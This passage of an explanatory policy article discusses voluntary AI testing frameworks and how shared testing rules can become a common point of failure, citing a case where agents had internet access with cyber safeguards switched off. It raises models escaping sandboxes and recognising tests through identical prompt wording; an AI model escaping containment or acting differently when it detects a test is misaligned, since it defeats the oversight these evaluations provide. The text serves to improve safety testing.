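Official standards have so far been largely advisory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August. The American agencies' practices for incident response are also voluntary, and the Australian publication is guidance. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to go further by enacting safety and security requirements for developers and the companies that host their models.

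Testers may have legal duties that these documents do not set out, since a voluntary testing framework does not change what the law requires. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and the affected organisations had not consented to the attacks.

### When the rules become a shared cause

Common rules could have helped in the Irregular case, but rules, like customs, can also be a coupling factor. AISI said it had been common practice in the field to give agents internet access and switch off the developers' cyber safeguards, so other testers who did the same would have been exposed to the same risk.

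Anthropic's new practices could have a similar weakness because they apply to all the partners that run these tests. If the list omits a way out of a sandbox, every partner might miss it. The danger is greater if they all use the same program to check the network, because a bug in it could make every sandbox appear sealed. Identical wording in prompts could also help models recognise a test.

Rules are less likely to cause such failures if they specify the result and leave the method open. For example, a rule could require that no machine in the exercise can reach the internet, but let each tester choose how to check. Two testers could then check each other's sandboxes with different tools. This costs more than running one standard program, so it makes most sense for tests of models that could do serious harm if they escaped.

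The rules also need version numbers and a list of the testers who follow them. If someone finds a gap in the rules, the people who wrote them can then warn every tester who relied on the old version, as with a bug in a harness.
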